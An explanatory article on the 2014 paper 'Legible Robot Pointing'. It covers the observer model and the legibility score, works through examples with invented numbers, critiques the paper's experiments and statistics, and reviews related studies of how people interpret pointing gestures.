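# "Legible Robot Pointing" by Holladay, Dragan and Srinivasa

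## The pointing problem and the idea of legible robot behaviour

Legible pointing means posing a robot's arm and hand so that a person watching can tell which object the robot means. In *Legible Robot Pointing* (2014), Holladay, Dragan and Srinivasa describe a robot that estimates what an observer would conclude from each possible pose, then takes the pose that makes the right conclusion most probable. The work belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together.

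In the paper's example, a robot points at the more distant of two bottles on a table. Its index finger is directly in line with that bottle, but a viewer cannot tell which bottle is the target because the finger could just as well be pointing at the nearer one. In a companion picture, the arm has moved further from its starting position, which takes more effort but makes the target clear.

People neither make nor read pointing gestures with the accuracy of a laser beam, which would show which bottle is meant in both pictures. Holladay and colleagues compare the finger to a torch, which throws light over a range of directions. Researchers who model how people point in conversation often use a similar idea, a cone that widens from the finger. The cone takes in every object the gesture might indicate, which can easily include two bottles.

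So a pointing pose must convey the goal object (written G), which is the one the robot intends. It must also avoid conveying any of the other candidate objects, which are the objects in the scene that the observer might mistake for the goal. Aiming straight at the further bottle helps to convey the goal but does nothing to rule out the bottle next to it.

*Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes pointing as a referential game, a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969. A sender produces a signal, and a listener uses it to work out which object the sender means. The signal succeeds if the listener picks the right object, so accurate aim matters only as far as it helps the listener do so.

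### The researchers and the earlier approaches

All three researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when they presented the paper at RO-MAN, an IEEE symposium on robot and human communication, in Edinburgh in August 2014. Holladay, the first author, was an undergraduate in the School of Computer Science, while Dragan and Srinivasa were at the Robotics Institute. In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan credits Holladay with leading the project. Holladay is now an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Srinivasa is a professor at the University of Washington.

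Earlier work in robotics mostly treated pointing as a matter of aim. One approach solves an inverse kinematics problem, finding the joint angles that line up an axis through the hand with the target point. Another uses vision to guide the hand until it lines up with the target. The confusing pose with the two bottles would count as a success under either approach.

Researchers in computer graphics had worked on making pointing clear, but they could use methods unavailable to a physical robot. A virtual character's arm can stretch all the way to the object, or the software can light the object up while the character points. Holladay and colleagues wanted the same clarity from a robot arm of fixed length, without lighting up the object.

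Earlier in 2014, Sauppé and Mutlu compared six kinds of deictic gesture in *Robot deictics*. Deictic gestures direct attention to something present, for instance by pointing at it, touching it or holding it up. Sauppé and Mutlu programmed a humanlike robot to perform the gestures and tested how well each one communicated in six settings with different physical, environmental and task conditions. Gestures that made contact with the object gave the highest accuracy overall, although some gestures worked better in particular settings.

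That finding suggests that the robot could solve the problem with the bottles by touching the right one, but often it can't because the object is out of reach or behind glass. People also tend to avoid contact when they point, even at things they could touch. A robot that points from a distance still needs a way to choose among the many poses that count as pointing.

### Legibility and predictability

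The method for choosing how to point came from the group's earlier work on robot arm motion. Roboticists already used the word "legible" for motion that reveals what a robot is about to do, but many of them expected predictable motion to be legible too, because people would see the robot's goal if it moved as they expected. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that the two properties are different and often conflict.

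Their definitions of legible and predictable motion rest on inferences that run in opposite directions. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the action, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. In a stock example from psychology, someone who sees a man pouring beans into a grinder infers that he will end up with a cup of coffee, while someone who already knows that he wants coffee expects him to pour the beans.

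Legibility is how well an observer can infer a robot's goal from its behaviour, including its gestures. Predictability is how well that behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

In a longer journal paper, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use handwriting to illustrate the difference between predictability and legibility. People write more carefully when others will read the text. In a diary they use their everyday handwriting, which is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it, but which may be very hard to read.

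In their main example, a red object stands on the left and a green one on the right, and a robot reaches for the green one. An observer who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight there, so the straight path is the predictable one. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't easily infer it from the start of that path, which would serve nearly as well for reaching the red object. If the hand instead swings out to the right, this second observer can tell very early that the goal is the green object, because that path would make no sense for reaching the red one. The detour looks odd, however, to the observer who already knew the goal.

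The detour is an exaggeration, meaning a departure from the direct path or pose that makes the other candidates less probable. It helps only when an observer could mistake another object for the target. If the green object were alone on the table, the straight path would be both predictable and legible, which may be why the two ideas were so easy to confuse.

Dragan and Srinivasa extend the definition of legibility to gestures by replacing the object that the hand grasps with the gesture's intended outcome, and they give the pointing project as an example. A reach takes time, so a legible reach has to reveal its goal early. The pointing model, however, scores only the pointing configuration P, the final pose that the arm adopts after leaving its starting configuration S, and not how soon the observer infers the goal.

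### A model of the person watching

To find a legible pose, the robot needs an observer model, a mathematical estimate of how likely a person watching would think each possible goal is. Holladay and colleagues base their model on the principle of rational action from infant psychology, which says that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, given the circumstances.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues found evidence of this expectation in one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). They used habituation, a standard method for studying subjects who cannot yet talk. Experimenters repeat a scene until the infant loses interest, then change it to see which changes renew that interest. In experiments of this kind, an animated figure jumps over a barrier to reach another figure. Infants interpret the jump as a means of reaching the other figure only if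 the barrier makes it necessary, and they show surprise when an agent pursues its goal inefficiently.

The infant doesn't need any beliefs about the figure's mind to do this. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which reports similar abilities at nine months, illustrates this with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing without adding that the chicken wanted to be there. This is useful when the agent is a machine, because observers can explain its actions without attributing desires to it. Dragan and Srinivasa cite a 2005 study by Kamewari and colleagues as evidence that the principle extends to robots.

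For pointing, Holladay and colleagues take the principle to mean that an observer expects the arm to stay fairly close to its starting configuration. This seems reasonable, but it extrapolates from the animated figures, which travelled to their goals, so observers could see an efficient route. A pointing finger stops short of the object, and it is less obvious what an efficient gesture looks like to an observer.

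The model represents efficiency with a pointing cost C, which each pose has for each candidate object. The cost is low when the finger has a clear line to that object and the arm has not moved far. An observer who applied the principle of rational action strictly would expect the lowest-cost pose and regard every other pose as impossible. Dragan and Srinivasa note, however, that people are unlikely to give zero probability to every movement except the optimum, especially to one that differs from it only slightly.

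The principle of maximum entropy supplies a softer rule. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose that all anyone knows about an agent is the average cost of what it does. Many different sets of probabilities would fit that average, and the principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, because any other choice would build in some further assumption. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this sort of choice the most "non-committal". Working out the maximum gives an exponential. With costs in suitable units, and with Pr for probability to keep it apart from the pose P, the rule for pointing is:

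Pr(P | G) ∝ e^(−C_G(P))

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing pose P if the goal is G, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Higher-cost poses remain possible, but a pose's probability falls exponentially with its cost, dropping to about 37% of its previous value with each extra unit.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had applied the principle to drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They modelled which routes drivers prefer and inferred a driver's destination from only part of the route. Inferring a destination this way is close to what a person does when watching a robot. The exponential is still a modelling choice, though. Nobody derived it from measurements of how people interpret pointing robots, so experiments are needed to test whether it suits real observers.

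So far the model runs from goal to pose, which is the direction of predictability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns it round:

Pr(G | P) ∝ Pr(P | G) × Pr(G)

Pr(G) is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought each object was as the target before the robot moved. The formula multiplies each object's prior by how well that object accounts for the pose, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

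This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. The goal is the further of two bottles, and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely. The robot can point directly or first shift its arm to one side. Each weight in the table is e raised to minus the cost.

| Pose (all costs invented) | Cost if the further bottle is the goal | Cost if the nearer bottle is the goal | Weight, further bottle | Weight, nearer bottle | Probability of the further bottle |
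|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Shifted | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 69% |

For the direct pose the calculation is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.50), or about 55%. That is barely better than a coin toss, much like the first picture of the bottles. (Using the weights in this way assumes that they would add up to the same total for each bottle if one summed over every possible pose. The paper's own formula makes the same simplification.)

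The shifted pose is less predictable than the direct one. An observer who knew that the robot meant the further bottle would give the shifted pose a weight of 0.50 and the direct pose a weight of 0.61. But the shifted pose is more legible, because the nearer bottle now explains it poorly. The weight for the nearer bottle falls from 0.50 to 0.22, which more than makes up for the smaller drop for the further bottle.

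The observer's prior beliefs can matter as much as the robot's pose. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the nearer bottle is twice as likely to be the target, perhaps because people usually ask for that one. The same weights then give the further bottle a probability of only 38% under the direct pose, so the observer would guess wrong. Under the shifted pose the probability is 53%, just enough for the observer to guess correctly.

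Dragan traces the gap between the two standards to the difference between inferring an intention and conveying one. An observer sees one action and works out which of several goals best explains it. The robot already has a goal and must find an action that makes the observer judge that goal more probable than the others. An action that is highly probable given a goal can therefore be a poor way to convey it. To be understood, the robot has to consider all the goals the observer might infer when it chooses a pose.

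## How the robot chooses a pose that the observer will read correctly

The robot first works out how well each pose points at each object. It converts these results into costs, and the costs into the probabilities an observer would assign to the objects. It then searches for the pose that gives the goal object the highest probability.

### The ray score

The ray model puts the comparison with a torch into numbers. It treats the pointing finger as the source of many rays that fan out around its axis, with more weight on those close to the axis. An object's ray score R is the share of the total weight that reaches it unblocked. Holladay and colleagues write it as:

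R_G(P) = ∫ δ(P, r, G) w(r) dr / ∫ w(r) dr

Here r is a ray and w(r) is its weight. The function δ equals 1 if the ray hits the goal object and 0 if it misses or hits something else first. Dividing by the total weight of the rays keeps R between 0 and 1.

Suppose the finger sends out only five rays, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right. If only the middle ray hits the goal, the goal scores 4/10, or 0.40. If the two rays on the right hit another object, that object scores 0.30. If that object then moves in front of the goal and blocks the middle ray as well, the goal's score falls to zero, even though the finger still points straight at it.

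### The pointing cost

The ray score on its own would be a poor guide to what people expect. As the finger approaches an object, more of the rays hit it, so R keeps rising until the finger is touching the object. But the principle of rational action favours poses close to the start, so the pointing cost adds a penalty for moving:

C_G(P) = (1 − R_G(P)) + (λ/M) × ||S − P||²

The first part is the share of the weight that does not reach the goal. The second part takes the squared distance between the starting configuration S and the pose P and divides it by M, the largest squared distance the robot could move, to give a value from 0 to 1. The constant λ sets how much movement matters. If λ is 0.5, moving as far as possible carries the same penalty as losing half of the ray score.

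Holladay and colleagues plotted the cost for a grid of finger positions, all aimed at the goal. The cost rose sharply around the other object, where that object blocked the rays. So other objects affect the cost, but only as obstacles. A bottle just beside the line of pointing doesn't change the goal's cost if it blocks no rays, even though an observer might easily mistake it for the goal.

### The legibility score

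The observer model fills this gap. Applying Bayes' rule to the weights e^(−C) gives the legibility score, which is the probability of the goal object given the pose:

L_G(P) = e^(−C_G(P)) / Σ_g e^(−C_g(P))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate objects, including the goal. The robot computes the cost of the same pose once for each candidate, as if that object were the goal.

To find the best pose, the robot can use gradient ascent. It starts with some pose p and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises L fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇L:

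∇L_G = Σ_g e^(−(C_G + C_g)) [∇C_g − ∇C_G] / (Σ_g e^(−C_g))²

For each other object g, the term in square brackets moves the robot towards poses with a higher cost if g is the target and a lower cost if the goal is the target. The exponential in front gives more weight to objects with a low cost, which the observer currently finds most probable, so the most likely misunderstanding has the largest influence on where the arm moves next.

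### Why effort drops out

The movement penalty has an odd fate in this formula. The arm has moved just as far whichever object the robot means, so every candidate's cost contains the same penalty. Each term e^(−C_g) splits into two factors:

e^(−C_g(P)) = e^(−(1 − R_g(P))) × e^(−(λ/M) × ||S − P||²)

The second factor appears in the numerator of L and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains depends only on the ray scores. (The proof printed in the paper has a plus sign in front of the penalty where there should be a minus, and Dragan repeats the slip in her thesis. It does no harm, because the factor cancels with either sign.)

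With two objects, dividing the top and bottom by the goal's term gives a simple expression:

L = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_goal − R_other)))

Only the gap between the two ray scores matters. The following example uses invented numbers and sets λ to 0.5.

| Pose (all scores and distances invented) | Ray score, goal | Ray score, other object | Squared distance as a share of the maximum | Cost C for the goal | Legibility score L |
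|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The cost is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 for pose A and 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 for pose B. Both poses point at the goal equally well, so a robot that minimizes cost chooses A, which takes less effort. A robot that maximizes legibility chooses B, because the gap between the ray scores is 0.35 for B and only 0.05 for A.

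The cancellation makes sense because a long movement can't help the observer decide between the bottles if it is equally surprising whichever one the robot means. But a real observer might think that the robot would be unlikely to lean across the table to indicate a bottle it could have pointed at from where it was. The model cannot represent this inference from effort.

The robot therefore doesn't need a value for λ to find the most legible pose, and Holladay and colleagues don't give one. The value does affect the lowest-cost pose, which they used for comparison in their experiments. A larger λ would have kept that pose closer to the starting pose.

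More awkwardly, the penalty meant to stop the robot from moving as close as possible to the object is now gone. Holladay and colleagues accept this, arguing that a robot that optimizes legibility will make whatever effort clarity requires, including moving closer to the goal. This fits Sauppé and Mutlu's finding that touching was the most accurate gesture overall.

If closeness or effort is a problem, the designer needs to add a separate limit, such as forbidding contact or restricting how far the arm travels. Another option is a trust region, a cap on inefficiency that Dragan and Srinivasa introduced for reaching movements in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). A maximum cost of 0.8, for instance, would rule out pose B.

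### What legible poses look like

Holladay and colleagues worked out the most legible finger position under several constraints, keeping the finger aimed at the goal. In one case, the robot may not touch the goal, which stands next to another object. The best position is on the side of the goal away from the other object, because the goal then blocks every ray that would otherwise have hit that object.

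This result assumes that rays stop at the first object they hit. A human observer may not assume this, since people sometimes point past a nearby object at something behind it. Such an observer could find the shielded pose ambiguous, although the model gives it a high score.

In another case, the robot has to point through a glass wall at objects behind it. It cannot get round the wall, and the other object blocks its view of the goal, so the hand has to move a long way along the glass to make the goal clear. The extra movement would greatly increase this position's pointing cost, but it doesn't affect the legibility score.

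The legibility score can also distinguish between poses with the same ray score. Holladay and colleagues compared two finger positions at the same distance from the goal. The other object blocked none of the rays heading for the goal in either position, so the goal's ray score was the same. The legibility scores differed because the other object was a more plausible target from one position than from the other. Likewise, the invented poses A and B both have a ray score of 0.40 for the goal but different legibility scores.

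So far the finger has always aimed at the goal. If the robot may also change the finger's angle, the model predicts that pointing slightly away from the goal can make the goal clearer. Suppose a finger aimed straight at the goal gives ray scores of 0.40 for the goal and 0.20 for the other object. The gap is 0.20 and L is 0.550. If the finger turns a little away from the other object, the scores might fall to 0.34 and 0.05. The goal loses some rays, but the gap grows to 0.29 and L rises to 0.572.

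This works because of the shape of the ray scores. When the finger aims at the middle of an unobstructed goal, the goal's score is at its peak, so a very small turn barely lowers it. The other object is off to one side, and its score is still falling as the finger turns away from it. A small turn therefore lowers the other object's score more than the goal's. Turning further helps until the goal's score starts to fall as fast as the other object's.

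How far the robot turns away from the other object depends on the weighting w, whose exact form Holladay and colleagues do not specify. If nearly all the weight is on the axis, as with a laser, a direct pose already gives the other object almost no weight, so the robot gains little by turning. With a broader beam, it gains more by exaggerating. Holladay and colleagues tested this prediction on people in a separate experiment.

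There is some evidence that people don't line up their arms exactly with what they point at. In *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation*, Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2025) used motion capture to record a right-handed actor pointing at single targets in 83 positions. They compared the direction of the forearm with the line from the hand to the target. On average, neither arm came close to full alignment.

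That is a reason to doubt that good pointing simply means good alignment, which much of the earlier work in robotics assumed. It is weaker support for exaggeration, because the actor had only one target to indicate at a time and so had no other object to angle away from. A finger can also be on target when the forearm isn't. Deichler and colleagues conclude that a pointing gesture should also count as successful if the other person recognizes the target, which is close to the idea behind the legibility score.

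### Whether L is really a probability

The legibility score L has the form of a probability, but its values are hard to interpret as actual probabilities. Ray scores lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and with two objects L cannot exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.731. Even if every ray hit the goal and none hit the other object, the observer would still, under the model, have more than a one in four chance of thinking that the robot meant the other object. The maximum falls to 0.576 with three objects and 0.23 with ten.

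The cause is a missing constant. In her thesis, Dragan derives the exponential rule for motion from the principle of maximum entropy, and the derivation produces a constant that multiplies the cost. She then absorbs it into the cost, which is harmless if one is free to choose the units. The pointing cost, however, has fixed units, because the ray score enters it with a weight of exactly 1. Putting the constant back, and calling it k, gives this for two objects:

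L = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (R_goal − R_other)))

If k is 10, pose A's score rises from 0.51 to 0.62 and pose B's from 0.59 to 0.97. These are more believable figures for a vague gesture and a clear one. With two objects, the robot would choose the same pose with or without the constant, because a larger gap means a higher L for any positive k.

That guarantee fails with three or more objects, as another invented example shows.

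| Pose (all ray scores invented) | Goal | Second object | Third object | L if k = 1 | L if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Even | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

The lopsided pose rules out the third object completely but leaves the second almost as plausible as the goal. The even pose makes both moderately less plausible than the goal. The lopsided pose scores slightly higher when k is 1, but the even pose scores much higher when k is 10, because a high k makes L depend mostly on the closest competitor. On a crowded table, the robot would need to know roughly how sharply people distinguish between ray scores to choose the best pose. Experiments could measure this, but the printed formula fixes k at 1.

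The formula also leaves out the priors, as if the observer initially found every object equally likely. Like the earlier example with the two bottles, it treats the weights as adding up to the same total for each object, which they generally won't. A large bottle in the open has many poses with high weights, so its probability should be spread more thinly among them than a small, half-hidden object's would be. If a pose has the same ray score for both objects, a full calculation with equal priors would give the small one a higher probability, since the robot had plenty of better ways to point at the large one. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for reaching includes a prior and a correction for each goal.

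With two objects, these simplifications also don't change which pose the robot chooses, because restoring the missing terms would multiply the odds by the same factor for every pose. Restoring them could change the choice when there are more than two objects.

### Finding the pose in practice

The robot can't apply the gradient formula directly because it has no exact expression for the gradient of the ray score. Whether a ray hits an object depends on the shapes and positions of everything in the scene, so the robot estimates the gradient numerically. It changes the pose slightly, casts the rays again and measures how the scores change. For an arm with seven joints, the simplest method casts the full set of rays eight times per step, once at the current pose and once after moving each joint slightly. Dragan notes that a robot would need a faster approximation to point legibly in real time.

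The scores can also change abruptly. Holladay and colleagues plotted L as the finger moved towards the goal, with the other object in various places. When the other object just touched the finger's path, it blocked all the rays at one point and L dropped suddenly. Gradient ascent only climbs from where it is, so it may stop at a minor peak on the wrong side of the drop.

To make the search manageable in their main study, Holladay and colleagues kept the finger aimed directly at the goal and varied only its position, within a two-dimensional plane and the arm's reach. This excluded exaggerated angles and any position above or below the plane. The resulting pose was the most legible in that restricted set, but a full search might have found a clearer one.

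Holladay and Srinivasa later worked on the more general problem of getting different robots to gesture. In *RoGuE* (2016), they describe gestures as constraints on where a robot may move and where its movement may end. A standard motion planner, which is software that finds a feasible path for the arm, can then produce the gesture in different surroundings. They demonstrated the system on four robots, including HERB, the two-armed robot from the pointing experiments.

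The abstract of *RoGuE* mentions neither the legibility score nor a model of the observer, so it doesn't support calling the system an application of the 2014 formula. But the two approaches could be combined. A constraint can define for a planner which poses count as pointing at a bottle. Many poses will usually satisfy it, and a legibility score could rank them.

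## What people understood from the robot's pointing

Holladay and colleagues tested their model by showing people pictures of HERB pointing at one of two objects on a table. The main experiment compared the most legible pose with the lowest-cost pose. Smaller experiments tested finer predictions, such as that angling the finger slightly away from its target can make the target clearer.

### The main experiment

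HERB's finger pointed straight at the target in both poses, and only the position of the hand differed. Four pictures showed each pose from the robot's left and from its right, because the observer's position can change how the geometry looks. The researchers recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each picture to 20 of them.

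Each participant saw only one of the four pictures. The target was the same in all four, so a person who had already seen one would have had an idea of the answer before seeing the next. In the model's terms, seeing the first picture would have changed the observer's prior.

Each participant chose the object they thought the robot meant and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Their confidence score equals the rating if the choice was right and minus the rating if it was wrong. Scores therefore range from −7, for someone certain of the wrong bottle, to 7, for someone certain of the right one. People who guess at random average about zero, no matter how confident they feel.

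The legible pose led to more correct answers (Wald χ² = 12.68, p < .001) and higher confidence scores (F(1,76) = 21.86, p < .0001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two poses were equally clear, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The viewpoint also affected confidence scores (p = .03), but its effect on the number of correct answers was not significant (p = .09).

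The lowest-cost pose was much harder to understand from one side than from the other, with average confidence scores differing by 3.85 points. The legible pose worked about equally well from both sides, with a difference of only 0.25 points, even though the model doesn't include the observer's position.

By a rough estimate from the printed figures, the legible pose raised the confidence score by a little over 4 points on average, about 6 from the harder viewpoint and 2.5 from the easier one. Holladay and colleagues don't report a separate test of confidence for each viewpoint. With 20 people per picture, a gain of 2.5 points would narrowly miss significance, so the evidence for the legible pose is strongest where the lowest-cost pose was confusing.

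Participants also rated how expected or natural the pose looked. The researchers had predicted that the legible pose would score lower because it gives up efficiency for clarity. It did so only from the easier viewpoint (p = .0446). The most efficient pose scored much lower from the harder viewpoint than from the easier one, although the arm was in the same position. Holladay and colleagues suggest that the pose was too unclear from the harder viewpoint to look natural.

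A simpler reason may be that participants had to guess the goal, whereas predictability concerns what an observer expects when they already know it. Anyone who picked the wrong bottle was probably judging how natural the pose looked for pointing at that bottle. This makes the rating a poor test of predictability, especially from the side where more people were confused.

### Two misprinted statistics

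Two of the paper's F statistics don't match their p-values. Both test an interaction, that is, whether the effect of the pose depended on the viewpoint. For the confidence score, the paper reports F(1,76) = 64.8 with p = .057, but an F that large would make p tiny. For the expectedness rating, it reports F(1,76) = 12.8 with p = .028, but the p-value for that F would be below .001. Dragan repeats both pairs of numbers in her thesis.

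The confidence figure can be traced. F is a ratio, with the variation due to an effect on top and the leftover variation between participants underneath. With 20 people per picture, the top of the ratio comes from the two viewpoint gaps:

20 × (3.85 − 0.25)² / 4 = 64.8

"Legible Robot Pointing" seems to give the numerator of the F ratio instead of F. Dividing 64.8 by the residual variance implied by the other results gives an F of about 3.74, which fits p = .057. The 12.8 is probably the same error, since an F of about 5 would fit p = .028.

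If the p-values are right, the main findings stand. "Legible Robot Pointing" also claims that the legible pose is less sensitive to viewpoint, but the evidence for this falls just short of the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .057), even though the gap between 3.85 and 0.25 looks large.

### Finer differences between poses

For the smaller experiments, Holladay and colleagues showed people two pictures side by side, told them which bottle the robot meant and asked how clearly each picture indicated it. Each comparison had 20 raters.

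In one comparison between two poses with the same ray score, people rated the pose with the higher legibility score as clearer (t(19) = 3.82, p = .0011). This is good evidence that a robot should account for what else its gesture might mean.

The evidence for exaggerating the finger's angle is weaker. The researchers chose the viewpoint that had favoured the lowest-cost pose and turned HERB's finger slightly away from the other bottle. The exaggerated pose got a higher average rating, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). They reran the study from the same side with the robot pointing at the other bottle, which was harder to make out from there. This time the exaggerated pose was significantly clearer (t(19) = 2.68, p = .0147).

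Running a second test after a null result makes a false positive more likely. If exaggeration did nothing, the probability of at least one significant result in two independent tests would be nearly 10%, up from 5% for one test. A simple correction is to double the p-value, and the result remains significant at about .03. It also makes sense that exaggeration would help more when the direction is hard to see, since the legible pose did so in the main experiment. But the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the first result, so it needs a separate test.

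The raters were also told the goal, so they could only judge which picture would have been clearer to someone else. They saw the pictures side by side, which made the difference between them obvious. The main experiment, where people had to guess the goal, is a better test of legibility.

### One table and two objects

The legible pose had the better average every time in the experiments, but Holladay and colleagues go too far when they write in their introduction that optimizing for legibility "never worsens" how clear a pose is. The 80 participants are enough to suggest that other people would respond in the same way, but they judged just one lowest-cost pose and one legible pose, with the same target each time. A different arrangement of objects might give a different result.

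The participants also saw no scenes with three or more objects, where the constant missing from the legibility formula can affect the robot's choice. The experiments therefore tested the formula in scenes where it is least likely to fail.

The researchers acknowledge that using still pictures was another limitation. They wanted later studies to use a robot in the room and show the whole gesture from its starting pose. This matters for the model because a picture of the final pose doesn't show how far the arm has moved. Participants could not have wondered why the robot moved its arm so far, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people draw conclusions from effort.

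### The nearest object and its rivals

The main experiment also required people to choose an object, even if both seemed equally likely. Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2020), in *That and There*, let people call a gesture ambiguous. They collected more than 7,290 responses to animations in which a simulated robot pointed at an object to pick up and then at the place to put it. After each animation, people saw a possible result and judged it correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

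When there was only one mug on the table, the robot could point quite far to one side and most people still accepted that it meant the mug. A separate group of 480 people rated how natural the gestures looked, and the less accurate ones were rated no lower. People were much stricter when the robot pointed at an empty spot to show where the mug should go, since any point on the table could be the intended spot.

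The researchers then put two mugs on the table and had the robot point somewhere between them. People preferred the mug nearer to where the finger's line met the table. But if the two distances differed by less than about 10 cm, they tended to call the gesture ambiguous.

Alikhani and colleagues conclude that a gesture picks out the object nearest the pointed spot, plus any other that is not significantly further from it. A cone of fixed width would instead pick out every object inside it. The examples below use invented distances and treat the area the cone covers as a circle with a radius of 20 cm.

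| Distance of each mug from the pointed spot | Fixed cone | Nearest object with a 10 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| One mug, 30 cm | Indicates nothing | Indicates the mug |
| Two mugs, 3 cm and 18 cm | Ambiguous | Indicates the nearer mug |
| Two mugs, 25 cm and 30 cm | Indicates nothing | Ambiguous |

The legibility score already has some of this flexibility. If there is only one candidate object, the score is 1 whatever the pose, which fits people's tolerance when there was a single mug. With two objects, the legibility score compares their ray scores with each other rather than with a fixed boundary. The beam must be wide enough to reach at least one mug, because otherwise both ray scores are zero and the model rates the mugs as equally likely, even when one is obviously nearer.

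People also used what they knew about the world. In another test, the robot pointed at the edge of a stack of blocks, where a new block would fall off. Only 9 of 30 people accepted a picture of the block balanced on the edge, while 26 of 30 accepted one with the block safely on top. When the researchers told people that the scene had no gravity, 24 of 30 accepted the block on the edge. The legibility formula leaves out such prior beliefs.

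The 10 cm margin may not hold on a real table. It comes from flat animations of simulated robots, and Alikhani and colleagues warn that perspective may have affected the answers. They had not yet tried their rule on a physical robot.

### The line that observers follow

The ray model assumes that people look along the finger. Psychology experiments on how people read human pointing only partly support this assumption. Herbort and Kunde (2015), in *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, showed 64 students a computer-generated man pointing at a vertical pole. The students clicked where they thought he was pointing. They also pointed at marks on a real pole while sensors recorded their posture.

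The students pointed by putting their fingertip on the line between their eye and the target, but when they watched the man from the side, they interpreted his pointing by extending the line of his arm and finger. Because the shoulder is lower than the eye, a raised arm slopes upwards more steeply than the line from the eye through the fingertip. In a further test with six pairs of people, the observers consistently guessed too high, and the error grew with distance.

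This may partly explain why the actor recorded by Deichler and colleagues didn't line the forearm up with the targets. It also means a robot that copied human pointing perfectly would be misunderstood in the same way. Herbort and Kunde recommend that artificial figures follow the observer's rule when being understood matters more than looking realistic. Rays drawn from the finger are closer to that rule than a line from the robot's head would be.

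But people don't extend the line quite straight. The next table shows how far the students' guesses moved along the pole when the man's arm or head tilted by 10 degrees. The straight-line figures are calculated from the geometry.

| Distance to the pole | Arm tilts 10°: guess moves | Arm tilts 10°: straight line moves | Head tilts 10°: guess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16.4 cm | about 18 cm | 0.1 cm |
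| 2 m | 27.0 cm | about 36 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 3 m | 35.3 cm | about 54 cm | 0.6 cm |

As the distance grows, the guesses drift back towards the height of the man's shoulder. Herbort and Kunde explain this with Bayes' rule. Observers combine the direction of the arm with a prior belief that targets tend to be near shoulder height, and they rely more on the prior when the target is further away and the line is harder to follow.

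The bend is small enough to ignore when a robot points at bottles within a metre or so, but not when it points across a room. If a robot lined up its arm exactly with something on a high shelf three metres away, people would probably look too low, so the robot would need to aim above it. A ray model for distant objects should therefore bend the beam in the same way.

The arm may also matter as much as the finger. People's guesses hardly changed when Herbort and Kunde showed them only the man's arm. His arm and finger formed a single line, but a robot's often don't. The ray model is based only on the finger, and we can't tell from these experiments which line people would follow if HERB's forearm pointed one way and its finger another.

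What people understand from pointing also depends on where they watch from. In *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures* (Herbort, Krause and Kunde, 2020), 24 women in virtual reality saw the same pointing figure either through its eyes or from 3.5 metres to its right. When they looked through its eyes, they raised its arm by about 17 degrees to point at something at eye level. When they watched from the side, they thought an arm at that angle was pointing to a spot 34 cm higher.

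People watching from the side were also much less consistent in judging how far left or right the figure was pointing, which from the side means judging depth. This could be why HERB's lowest-cost pose was so much less clear from one side, although the two studies used different scenes. Herbort and colleagues cite the 2014 method and suggest that it might work better if it accounted for the observer's viewpoint. Holladay and colleagues had named this as the main improvement their model needed.

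### Moving arms and the robot's gaze

Unlike these experiments, *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025) used a real robot that moved in front of people. The 28 participants sat opposite NICO, a small humanoid, with a touchscreen between them. NICO moved its hand towards one of seven points on the screen but stopped 60% or 80% of the way there. After a beep, the participant touched the screen where they thought the hand was going.

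In some trials NICO only turned its head towards the target, in some it only moved its arm, and in others it did both. People were most accurate when the head and arm indicated the same target. The head alone was a better guide than the arm at 60% of its path, but worse than the arm at 80%. People responded fastest when NICO only turned its head.

In the trials with arm movement, guesses were on average 121 mm from the target when the arm stopped at 60% and 85 mm when it stopped at 80%. Practice could explain some of that improvement, because everyone did the 60% trials first. Practice is less likely to explain the benefit of combining head and arm, because Lúčny and colleagues varied whether people saw the arm alone before or after the combination.

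The benefit of gaze seems to conflict with Herbort and Kunde's results, in which tilting the head made almost no difference. The tilt probably mattered little because their figure had finished pointing, so its arm already gave people a clear line to follow. The head can help more when the movement is unfinished. The 2014 model scores only the finished pose and does not account for the head, though Holladay and colleagues hoped to extend it to gaze.

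### Gestures learned from people

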